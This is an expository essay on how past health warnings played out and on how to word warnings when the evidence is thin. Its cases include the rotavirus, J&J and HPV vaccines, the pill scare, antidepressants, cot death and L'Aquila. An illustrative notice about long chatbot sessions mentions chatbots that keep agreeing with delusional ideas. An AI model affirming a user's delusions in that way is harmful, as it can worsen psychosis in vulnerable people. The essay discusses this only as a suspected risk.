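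## What correct, mistaken and late health warnings have done

An expert who applies the warning threshold usually has to guess C, the loss from following a warning, and G, the harm the warning would prevent. Researchers have measured parts of both for some past warnings by counting how many people followed the advice and tracking what happened to them. They found that a warning about a real harm can do more harm than it prevents, and that mild advice can have almost the same effect as a ban.

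### Fifteen infants and a rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the late 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed about 20. A rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, went on sale in August 1998. By the following July, the US vaccine reporting system had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. Eight needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

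The number of reported cases alone gave no cause for concern. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) estimates that after 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 infants would develop intussusception within a week of a dose by chance. Only 12 of the 15 reported cases had begun within a week.

CDC was worried anyway, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. Trials before the vaccine was licensed had also found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among 4,600 others, a difference that could have been chance. Two small studies then also suggested a higher risk. In northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was almost six times the rate in unvaccinated infants of similar age, though the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five of the 18 infants with the condition had been vaccinated, all five within the previous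 two weeks.

On 16 July, CDC advised doctors to postpone the rotavirus vaccine until November, while stating that the data did not establish a causal link. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected more data within several months. A short postponement would reduce infants' protection very little, so weaker evidence was enough to justify the warning. CDC also told parents of recently vaccinated infants which symptoms to watch for.

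Later studies provided much clearer evidence. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) reports that infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after their first dose as unvaccinated infants. That came to one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. In October 1999 CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

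Doctors had been giving about 167,000 doses a month. If they had continued until November, and a third of those doses had been first doses, nearly 200,000 more infants would have started the course and roughly 20 to 40 of them would have developed an obstruction. Iskander and colleagues call the suspension "life-saving" and compare it to the removal of the Broad Street pump handle during London's 1854 cholera outbreak. That seems to overstate the benefit of preventing a few dozen cases of a condition from which most infants recover with prompt treatment.

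The announcement also led to more reports. By the end of 1999 the system had received 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, compared with 15 in early July. Medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of the 112, so the publicity mostly brought in real, previously unreported cases.

The permanent withdrawal is harder to judge than the suspension. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* explains that experts believed oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. But rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 children a year worldwide, mostly in places where treatment was harder to get. A vaccine that blocked the bowel of one or two infants in 10,000 could have prevented many more deaths there than it caused. American infants did not have another rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

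### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, CDC and FDA (2021) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They were reviewing six cases in which recipients had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low platelet count. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then.

The six cases were better evidence than the 15 had been for the rotavirus vaccine. Clots in those veins together with a low platelet count are so rare that doctors would expect hardly any cases by coincidence. European doctors had also just described the same illness after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a similar virus to carry its genetic material. The cases therefore met two of Venning's criteria for a convincing report, a repeated rare event and a known reaction to a related product. Telling doctors quickly also mattered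 because heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

By 21 April there were 15 confirmed cases, 13 of them in women under 50, and three patients had died. CDC's advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning about the clots. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes a model which predicted that resuming would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths in six months and cause 26 clotting cases, though the margin was much narrower for younger women.

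| Per million doses | Women aged 18–49 | Women aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented** | 297 | 2,454 |
| **COVID-19 deaths prevented** | 6 | 394 |
| **Clotting cases expected** | 7 | 1 |

The four members who voted against wanted a stronger warning for women under 50. They had a good case, because these figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine. A woman of 35 who could get one of the mRNA vaccines, which had not caused the clots, had little reason to accept the risk. In December 2021 the committee compared the vaccines with each other and unanimously preferred the mRNA ones. The following May, the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to people who could not get or would refuse another. *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) treats the causal link as established and counts 60 confirmed cases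 and nine deaths.

The agencies were therefore right about the harm, but the pause can have prevented very little of it. At the earlier pace, Americans would have received about 1.6 million doses in those ten days. At the rates Farizo and colleagues give, those doses would have led to about five clotting cases and one death. Better treatment doesn't seem to have saved many lives either, since the share of cases that were fatal did not fall after the pause.

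Critics feared that the pause would put people off vaccines in general. It reduced willingness to take the paused vaccine from 49% to 19% within a week, but whether the doubts spread to other vaccines is disputed.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 during it, then levelled off. Some of this rise would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because willing people got vaccinated and left the group. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling and began to rise during the pause, so the average may hide a temporary effect. In *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use*, a survey by the COVID-19 Consortium for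 Understanding the Public's Policy Preferences Across States, hesitancy fell slightly among people who answered both before and after the pause.

Kohler's Stanford honours thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), reaches the opposite conclusion using vaccination counts. Kohler estimates that the pause reduced first doses of all brands by 1.2 million a week, leaving 11 million fewer people vaccinated by mid-June, and that it may have led to as many as 500 additional deaths. Vaccination counts are better evidence than survey answers. But the pause applied to the whole country at once, so Kohler had to compare the real numbers with a model's prediction. Vaccination was probably about to slow anyway, because most of the keenest people had already had their doses.

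*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared countries that suspended the vaccine in March 2021 with countries that did not. According to PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies, vaccination fell by less than 1% in the countries that paused, which was not a statistically significant difference. The review also found little sign that doubts spread to other vaccines.

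The European result makes a loss of 11 million vaccinations hard to believe. But even if Kohler's estimate is ten times too high, the American pause led to about 50 deaths while preventing about one. Defenders can plausibly reply that people trust an agency more when it investigates clots openly, and that hiding them would have done worse damage once the news came out, but none of these studies measured either effect.

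The same pause did more harm in South Africa because the country had no other vaccine to use. Its vaccination programme stopped for two weeks as a third wave of infections was beginning.

### Japan and the HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer. Japan began offering girls a free HPV vaccine in 2010 and added the vaccine to its national programme in April 2013. Some girls then reported lasting pain and difficulty moving, and television programmes showed these girls. In June the government stopped actively recommending the vaccine, though girls could still get it free.

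After Japan's government stopped recommending the vaccine, the share of girls who had it fell from more than 70% to less than 1%. Officials had not banned the vaccine or called it dangerous, but parents evidently took the change as a warning. Later research did not support their fears. In a survey of about 30,000 young women in Nagoya, for example, those who had been vaccinated were no more likely overall to have the suspected symptoms. The government did not resume its recommendation until April 2022.

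Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* (2020) reports a model's estimate that the fall in vaccination among women born between 1994 and 2007 could lead to 25,000 additional cases of cervical cancer and more than 5,000 additional deaths. Reuters reported a larger figure from the same research, 10,800 preventable deaths over 50 years, which assumed that Japan would never reverse its policy. These predictions mostly concern cancers decades away, and they depend on how many women catch up on missed doses and attend screening. According to a summary by the European Society for Medical Oncology, Japan could still prevent most of the additional cancers and deaths by restoring vaccination quickly.

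Most of the harm from Japan's suspension of its HPV vaccine recommendation came from the delay in ending it. A suspension of a few months would have done little damage, because a girl vaccinated in the autumn instead of the spring is almost as well protected, but Japan's "temporary" measure lasted almost nine years. CDC took a similar step with the rotavirus vaccine, but it said when its advice would end and had studies under way that would produce results by then.

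### Britain's contraceptive pill scare

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene, two newer hormones, roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot in the veins compared with older pills. The committee had early results from three studies that agreed fairly well. It wrote to doctors and advised women not to stop taking the pill before speaking to a doctor.

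The risk had doubled from about 15 to 30 cases per 100,000 women a year. Most women heard only that it had doubled, and many stopped taking the pill. The following year, England and Wales had about 13,000 more abortions than in the year before. The warning probably caused most of that increase, though the number of abortions also varies from year to year for other reasons.

About 1.5 million women had been using the newer pills. If all of them had switched safely to older ones, the warning would have prevented about 225 clots a year, of which perhaps two to five would have been fatal. Pregnancy causes more clots than either kind of pill, so some of the women who stopped taking the pill raised their risk of a clot by becoming pregnant.

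Later studies have mostly confirmed that the newer pills carry a somewhat higher risk. A warning that gave the absolute risks and made it easy to change brands without a gap in use could have done some good.

### Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in the young

In 2003 and 2004, British and American regulators warned that antidepressants might make some young people suicidal. The evidence was unusually good for an early warning, because it came from randomised trials. The FDA combined 24 of them, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents, and found suicidal thinking or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials killed themselves. In October 2004, the FDA ordered its most prominent warning, a black box on the label, and asked doctors to watch young patients closely.

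The advice was to monitor patients, but doctors also prescribed less. Researchers disagree about what followed.

- In the United States and the Netherlands, one group found that prescriptions to young people fell by about 22% after the warnings. Youth suicides rose by 14% in the United States between 2003 and 2004 and by 49% in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2005. Critics point out that much of the American fall in prescribing came after the rise in suicides, and the Dutch figure is based on small numbers.
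- Another American group used the records of 11 health plans. Antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% relative to the earlier trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22%, but suicides did not measurably change. Poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, because some are accidents and many attempts involve other methods.
- In England, prescribing to under-18s fell by about half, with no accompanying rise in suicides or in hospital admissions for self-harm.

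The English result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any large fall in prescribing leads to more suicides. British regulators had continued to support fluoxetine, the drug with the best evidence in young people, and this may have limited the damage. The warnings may also have protected some patients and left others with untreated depression. Suicide is so rare at this age that these two effects may be impossible to separate even in national statistics.

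### Putting babies to sleep on their backs

From the 1940s, many childcare experts recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared that babies on their backs might choke on vomit. This precautionary advice killed a great many children, because babies who sleep on their fronts are much more likely to die suddenly and without explanation (sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death).

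Britain launched its national campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs in 1991, and cot deaths fell by more than half within a few years. In 2005, researchers in London pooled the old studies to see how early someone could have noticed the danger. They found that by 1970 the combined evidence suggested that sleeping on the front roughly tripled the odds of cot death compared with sleeping on the back. They estimated that a systematic review at that time might have led to advice that prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

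The evidence in 1970 was not conclusive. The confidence interval for the tripled odds ran from about 1.2 to 7.5, and parents may have misremembered how their babies had slept. But turning a baby over takes almost no effort, so even a modest probability of harm would have justified the advice. Researchers needed only to combine the existing studies.

### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol, an American brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), because of a possible link with autism. The FDA gave much milder advice in a letter to doctors the same day. It said that some studies had found an association but nobody had established a causal relationship, and suggested that doctors consider minimising the drug's use for routine low-grade fevers.

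Several studies had found more autism among children whose mothers took acetaminophen during pregnancy. But women take it because they have a fever, an infection or pain, and these or some inherited trait might explain the difference. In 2024, Swedish researchers partly addressed this problem with data on nearly 2.5 million children. Autism was slightly more common in exposed children, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug during only one of the pregnancies. This is strong evidence against a large effect, though it can't exclude a small one or a risk limited to heavy use.

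The alternatives to acetaminophen during pregnancy are poor. An untreated high fever can harm a fetus, and the FDA advises against ibuprofen and similar painkillers from about the 20th week. Suggesting that women take no more acetaminophen than they need has little downside, and doctors were already doing so. Telling them to avoid it altogether requires far stronger evidence than there was in September 2025.

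### The cases compared

| Warning | Evidence at the time | Advice | Measured or modelled effect | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rotavirus vaccine, 1999** | 15 reports and two small studies | Postpone until November | Perhaps 20–40 bowel obstructions prevented by November | Harm real |
| **Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021** | Six very unusual cases, similar ones in Europe | Pause, which lasted ten days | About one clotting death prevented, disputed loss of vaccinations | Harm real |
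| **HPV vaccine, Japan, 2013** | Reports of pain and movement problems | Recommendation suspended | Uptake below 1%, over 5,000 deaths predicted | No link found |
| **Newer pills, Britain, 1995** | Three studies | Consult a doctor about changing pills | About 13,000 more abortions in a year | Harm probably real, but small |
| **Antidepressants, 2003–04** | Randomised trials | Monitor young patients, and in Britain avoid most of the drugs | Fewer prescriptions, disputed effect on suicides | Suicidal thoughts real, net effect disputed |
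| **Babies' sleeping position, 1991** | Many studies, some from before 1970 | Put babies on their backs | Cot deaths more than halved | Harm real, warning about 20 years late |
| **Acetaminophen in pregnancy, 2025** | Conflicting observational studies | Avoid it (president) or consider using less (FDA) | Effect on mothers and babies not yet known | No link between siblings |

The strength of the evidence is a poor guide to how much good these warnings did. Regulators had three studies when they warned about the pill, while CDC had 15 reports, matching the number expected by chance, when it issued the rotavirus warning. Yet the rotavirus warning did much better. CDC's advice was easy to follow and people lost almost nothing by following it, while many women who stopped taking the pill had no other contraception ready.

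People also did more than officials asked. The British committee told women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, the FDA told doctors to monitor young patients, and Japan kept the HPV vaccine free. An expert estimating C should therefore base it on how people are likely to respond to the advice, which may be quite different from what it recommends. If psychiatrists suggest shorter chats with a chatbot, for example, some users will stop using it completely and others will ignore the advice.

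### Are false alarms rare?

Seven well-known cases can't show how often warnings are mistaken. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out by collecting 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms and concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

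A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, lists all the cases.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| **Evidence unsettled** | 32 | Mobile phones |
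| **Alarm, but no regulation** | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| **Critics overlooked other harms** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Precaution would create another risk** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 swine flu programme, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

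Four false alarms in 88 cases is 5%, but the percentage depends heavily on which cases are counted. Among the 32 cases that turned out to be either a real risk or a false alarm, four were false, or one in eight. If the 11 alarms without regulation were all false too, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is too high, because at least one of the 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure women. Still, an assessment of public warnings has to include this group. The MMR scare led British parents to refuse a safe vaccine, and Hansen and Tickner exclude it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but their definition also leaves out government statements that don't restrict anything, so Japan's decision on the HPV vaccine might not have counted either.

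The standard of proof also tends to keep the count of false alarms low, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that WHO's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A false alarm can therefore remain unsettled for decades.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers also classified risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, some of the 28 risks they classified as real should be classified as unsettled. That would weaken the finding, but it wouldn't show that those alarms were false.

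Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. Few of the books' examples turned out to be false alarms, even though one would expect such books to be full of them. That is a good reason to check the next example a critic offers. But the result only measures how reliable those critics were. Measuring how often warnings are false would require a list of all warnings, including the many that nobody wrote a book about.

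For the same reason, the cases don't support Hansen and Tickner's statement that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed ones. The missed alarms they refer to come mainly from an earlier volume whose case studies were all missed alarms. The volume's editors did invite industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, which is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

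Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false alarms are rare because agencies usually wait for strong evidence before they regulate. That is plausible, but it makes the low number less reassuring, because agencies that start to act on weaker evidence will have more false alarms than the past record predicts. False alarms are probably common among weak first reports, as Venning's unverified drug reactions suggest, and much less common among regulations, because agencies investigate before they regulate. Early advice to the public falls somewhere between the two.

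Epidemiologists have a related dispute about their own research. *Epidemiology, public health, and the rhetoric of false positives* (Blair, Saracci and colleagues, 2009) responded to a paper that cited false positives in cancer studies when calling for more modesty.

### How hindsight distorts the list

A warning can be a good decision even if it turns out to be a false alarm, and a bad one even if the risk is real. In 1977, the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not apply to people. Hansen and Tickner count the label as a false alarm but think it was justified, since nobody could have known this at the time. They correctly classify Britain's pill scare as a real risk, but a reader could easily take that to mean the warning did more good than harm.

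A warning can also prevent people from discovering that it was right. If the rotavirus vaccine had been kept off the market in 1998 because of the five cases of bowel obstruction in its trials, no infant would have developed an obstruction from it afterwards, and researchers could not have run the large studies that established the link. Critics might now cite the decision as an example of needless precaution.

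Missed alarms have the opposite problem, because we know which early clues turned out to matter. The estimate of 50,000 preventable cot deaths starts from a danger that later research confirmed. In 1970 there must have been many other weak associations between parents' habits and infant deaths, most of which turned out not to matter. Acting on every association of that strength would have produced false alarms too. The estimate doesn't include them, though many might have been harmless if the advice was as easy to follow as turning a baby over.

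To avoid these distortions, agencies could publish two estimates with each warning: how likely they think the harm is, and what they expect people to lose by following the advice. They could then check both estimates some years later. If an agency warned about 50 harms that it considered each 20% likely, and ten proved real, its probability estimates would have been accurate, even though 40 of its warnings were false alarms.

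## How to word a warning when the evidence is thin

An agency can be right about a danger and still do harm by wording its warning badly, as British regulators did with their 1995 warning about the pill. Thin evidence makes a warning harder to write, because the agency has to tell people what to do and, in the same few lines, admit that the reason for doing it may turn out to be wrong.

Suppose a health agency wants to publish a short notice about long chatbot sessions. This is a poor version:

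> Experts warn of a link between AI chatbots and psychosis. Users may be at increased risk. Symptoms can include anxiety, tiredness, poor sleep, low mood and difficulty concentrating. Everyone should limit their use of chatbots until scientists know more.

The agency could defend every sentence of this warning, but readers can't do much with it. They can't tell who the experts are, whether "a link" means a cause, or how much use is too much. "Until scientists know more" could mean ten years. Most people have had one of the listed symptoms in the past week. Someone who talks to a chatbot when suicidal might stop abruptly.

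A better notice answers seven questions:

1. What have people reported?
2. What does nobody know yet?
3. Who is at risk?
4. What should they do?
5. What should they not stop doing?
6. What would change the advice?
7. When will the agency review it?

> This advice is for people who have had psychosis or mania. Psychiatrists in several countries have described patients whose delusions got worse during weeks of long conversations with AI chatbots. We don't know whether the chatbots caused this, because people who are becoming ill may also chat more. Our advisers think there is a 50% to 80% chance that chatbots make these illnesses worse, but nobody has measured how often it happens. For now, finish long chats before your usual bedtime. If you are sleeping much less than usual, or a chatbot keeps agreeing with ideas that worry your family or friends, contact your doctor. You can go on using chatbots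 for everyday tasks. Keep taking your medication, whatever a chatbot says about it, and speak to your doctor before changing it. If you feel suicidal, please contact a person. In the United States you can call or text 988 at any hour. We will review this advice by 1 June 2027, or sooner if a popular chatbot changes a lot. If good studies find that long chats don't make these illnesses worse, we will withdraw the warning.

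The 50% to 80% range is invented, and a real agency would have to ask its advisers for one. A reader could easily take 50% as her own chance of becoming psychotic, so the notice attaches the number to the claim about chatbots and adds that nobody knows how often the harm occurs.

If a newspaper has room for only one sentence, it could print "If you have had psychosis or mania, finish long chatbot conversations before bedtime, because doctors suspect, but have not shown, that these conversations can make the illness worse." This keeps the intended audience, the recommended action and the uncertainty, and leaves other details for a longer version.

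### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Many officials leave out the doubt because they expect people to trust them less if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-style texts about figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a range, and some with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

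The table gives the combined effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How the text expressed doubt | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| **A numerical range** | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| **A sentence in words** | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range therefore barely lowered trust, and a vague sentence lowered it more. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but people didn't notice that it expressed doubt. In a later version of the experiment on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. When the article gave the rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", readers saw the figure as slightly less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians didn't fall.

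The comparison between numbers and words isn't quite fair, because a range tells readers how wrong the figure might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess, and they seem to guess something worse. But an agency that writes "may" and "possibly" also leaves its readers to guess, so it should still say how wrong it might be wherever it can.

The result may not apply to a question like whether chatbots worsen psychosis. Statisticians can calculate the margin of error around an unemployment rate, but a range of 50% to 80% on the chatbot question is a summary of opinions. Van der Bles and colleagues call for research on how people react to doubts about the quality of the evidence, which is the main kind of doubt here. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also describes a study with a different result, in which people trusted scientists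 less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number.

Openness can also make people less willing to follow the advice. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues published in 2021, with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. When a description of a COVID-19 vaccine disclosed its drawbacks, fewer people wanted the vaccine, but people trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance was no better at persuading people to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust. An agency that will have to speak again about next year's chatbots therefore has more to lose by hiding its doubts than one that expects to warn the public only once.

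### When a confident claim fails

Trust matters most when the advice changes. In November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that a vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

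Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but it fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had heard the confident version, and their willingness to be vaccinated also dropped more. Admitting doubt did not lower trust or willingness at the start, and it made the later drops smaller, even though 40% was outside the range too.

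The confident official also promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one only hoped it would. Some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to the broken promise rather than to false precision. The study also measured what people said about an imaginary vaccine, so the size of the effect in real life is unknown. The direction of the effect is plausible, and it fits what happened to officials who said flatly that masks didn't protect the public and had to reverse themselves within weeks.

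*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed messages they couldn't understand and 61% blamed missing information. People are not very good at explaining their own opinions, and some would have been sceptical anyway. Still, more respondents complained about clarity than about omissions, which matters because adding every caveat to a notice can make it unreadable.

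### Do false alarms wear people out?

An agency that warns on thin evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the usual worry is that people will ignore its next warning. In Carnation, a town in Washington State where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied the problem with a game. About 350 students each managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worth it whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer advised the students each night on whether to salt. The researchers varied how readily it recommended salting, and also told some students the chance of a freeze.

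At the correct threshold of 20%, 64% of the computer's recommendations to use salt were false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised the share to 68%, and students followed the advice less and made worse decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers considered the effect moderate. But raising the threshold to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's model might suggest, didn't significantly change compliance or the quality of the decisions.

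Telling students the chance of frost helped much more. At the 20% threshold, the average expected loss per night was about $1,050 for those who got only advice and $991 for those who also got the probability. Perfect play would have cost $920, so the extra number removed almost half of the avoidable loss. An agency that worries about false alarms should therefore try stating the odds before it decides to warn less often. (The false-alarm rates in the game only ranged from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what happens when nearly every warning is wrong, or hardly any.)

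Tornado warnings are a harsher test, because about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms and ignoring a real one can be fatal. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for other differences. That suggests people had stopped taking shelter, but casualty records don't show how people responded to the warnings.

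Surveys do, and they disagree:

- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people soon after tornado warnings in their counties. For every ten percentage points by which a county's false-alarm rate was higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower.
- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

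Both teams found that people had little idea how common false alarms were. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% rated them as very rare, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. Very frequent false alarms probably do discourage people from sheltering, but the evidence doesn't support withholding a warning to avoid a single false alarm.

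A single false alarm did little harm in Israel in October 2024. An automatic system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and sent its first public alert to more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning* reports that most of the 1,043 people surveyed soon afterwards were still motivated to follow such alerts.

False alarms about chatbots would also be less visible than false alarms about tornadoes. A family sheltering in a cellar soon learns that no tornado came, but a man who shortens his chats and stays well can't tell whether the advice helped. He will learn that it was mistaken only if someone tells him, and what he hears then matters a great deal. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reviews research on several kinds of hazard and concludes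 that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding as long as they understand the basis for the warning. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk rather than as predictions, which visibly fail when nothing erupts. Likewise, a warning that doctors suspect chatbots cause psychosis would still be accurate if the suspicion proved wrong, unlike a warning that chatbots cause psychosis.

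### Too many warnings at once

Agencies can also exhaust people by warning of every possible harm. Tan, Petrie and colleagues (2014), in *Unhelpful information about adverse drug reactions*, looked up 15 common medicines in sources that patients and doctors use. For eight of the drugs, the typical source listed more than 50 possible reactions. For three, at least one source listed more than 150. Nine of the 20 most common everyday symptoms appeared in over half of the documents. Few sources indicated how good the evidence was.

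Long lists of possible reactions make the important ones harder to notice. They can also produce symptoms, because people who expect a side effect are more likely to experience it, even on a dummy pill. Doctors call this the nocebo effect. Tan and colleagues report that giving the risk as a number reduces the effect, while describing it in words tends to make people expect more and worse reactions. For example, a "common" reaction is officially defined in Europe as one that affects between one in 100 and one in ten patients, but a worried patient may well imagine a higher risk.

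The poor notice has this fault because it lists tiredness and poor concentration, which anyone reading it can find in themselves. The better notice mentions only two signs: a marked loss of sleep, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with ideas that alarm other people. Nobody has shown that a notice can cause delusions by suggestion, but it could certainly frighten people who are only tired.

Blanket warnings can also lower trust in accurate information. In an experiment described in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner about the reputation of sources lowered people's average rating of accurate search results from 2.72 to 2.47. A banner saying that the results were changing quickly had no effect. If a warning like "don't trust chatbots" has the same effect as the reputation banner, some users may dismiss a chatbot that tells them to see a doctor.

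### Evidence or instructions?

Three of van der Bles's collaborators have argued elsewhere that experts should describe the evidence, good and bad, and let people decide according to their own values, rather than try to persuade them. Disaster researchers tend to put more weight on instructions. Someone with a fire approaching needs to know which road to take, and a balanced account of the evidence can take up the time she needs to escape.

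*Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* distinguishes people who favour openness because they expect it to increase vaccination from those who want to preserve trust and those who consider it an ethical duty. The first reason is the weakest. In one of that paper's experiments, detailed information about the vaccines had no significant effect on whether 2,097 British participants intended to have one, and Petersen's team found that disclosing drawbacks put people off. Someone who regards openness as a duty would carry on even when it doesn't persuade, whereas anyone who is open only because it persuades should then stop.

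People who are given only the evidence may not act when they should. In an earlier round of experiments with the road-salting game, students who saw only the temperature and the chance of frost did better overall than those who weren't told the chance. But when the chance was around 20%, just above the break-even point, they salted too seldom. One in five sounds unlikely, even when the possible loss is large enough to justify acting. A patient whose psychiatrist tells her only that there is a 20% chance of harm may think she can ignore it.

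Students who received only the computer's advice did no better. They mostly ignored it, and explaining how the computer had worked out its threshold didn't help. Students did best when they had both the advice and the probability. Economists who ran a similar game also found that combining a recommendation with a probability gave most of the benefit of each.

An agency can give an instruction and, in the same notice, explain the reason for it and how uncertain that reason is. How forceful the instruction should be depends on the evidence and on how much people differ. A fire warning can be forceful because the evidence is overwhelming and nearly everyone wants the same thing. The evidence about chatbots is thin, and advice that is trivial for one person may be painful for another. An agency that tries to persuade people to do something assumes it is good for them, but when the evidence is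 thin, the agency doesn't know that.

### L'Aquila: reassurance is advice too

Experts who are reluctant to warn people often reassure them instead. In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March six scientists met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. In a television interview that day, De Bernardinis said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed when the reporter suggested that people could have a glass of wine.

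Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila usually went outdoors after a tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Two tremors struck in the hours before the earthquake, and some survivors said their relatives had stayed in bed because of what they had heard.

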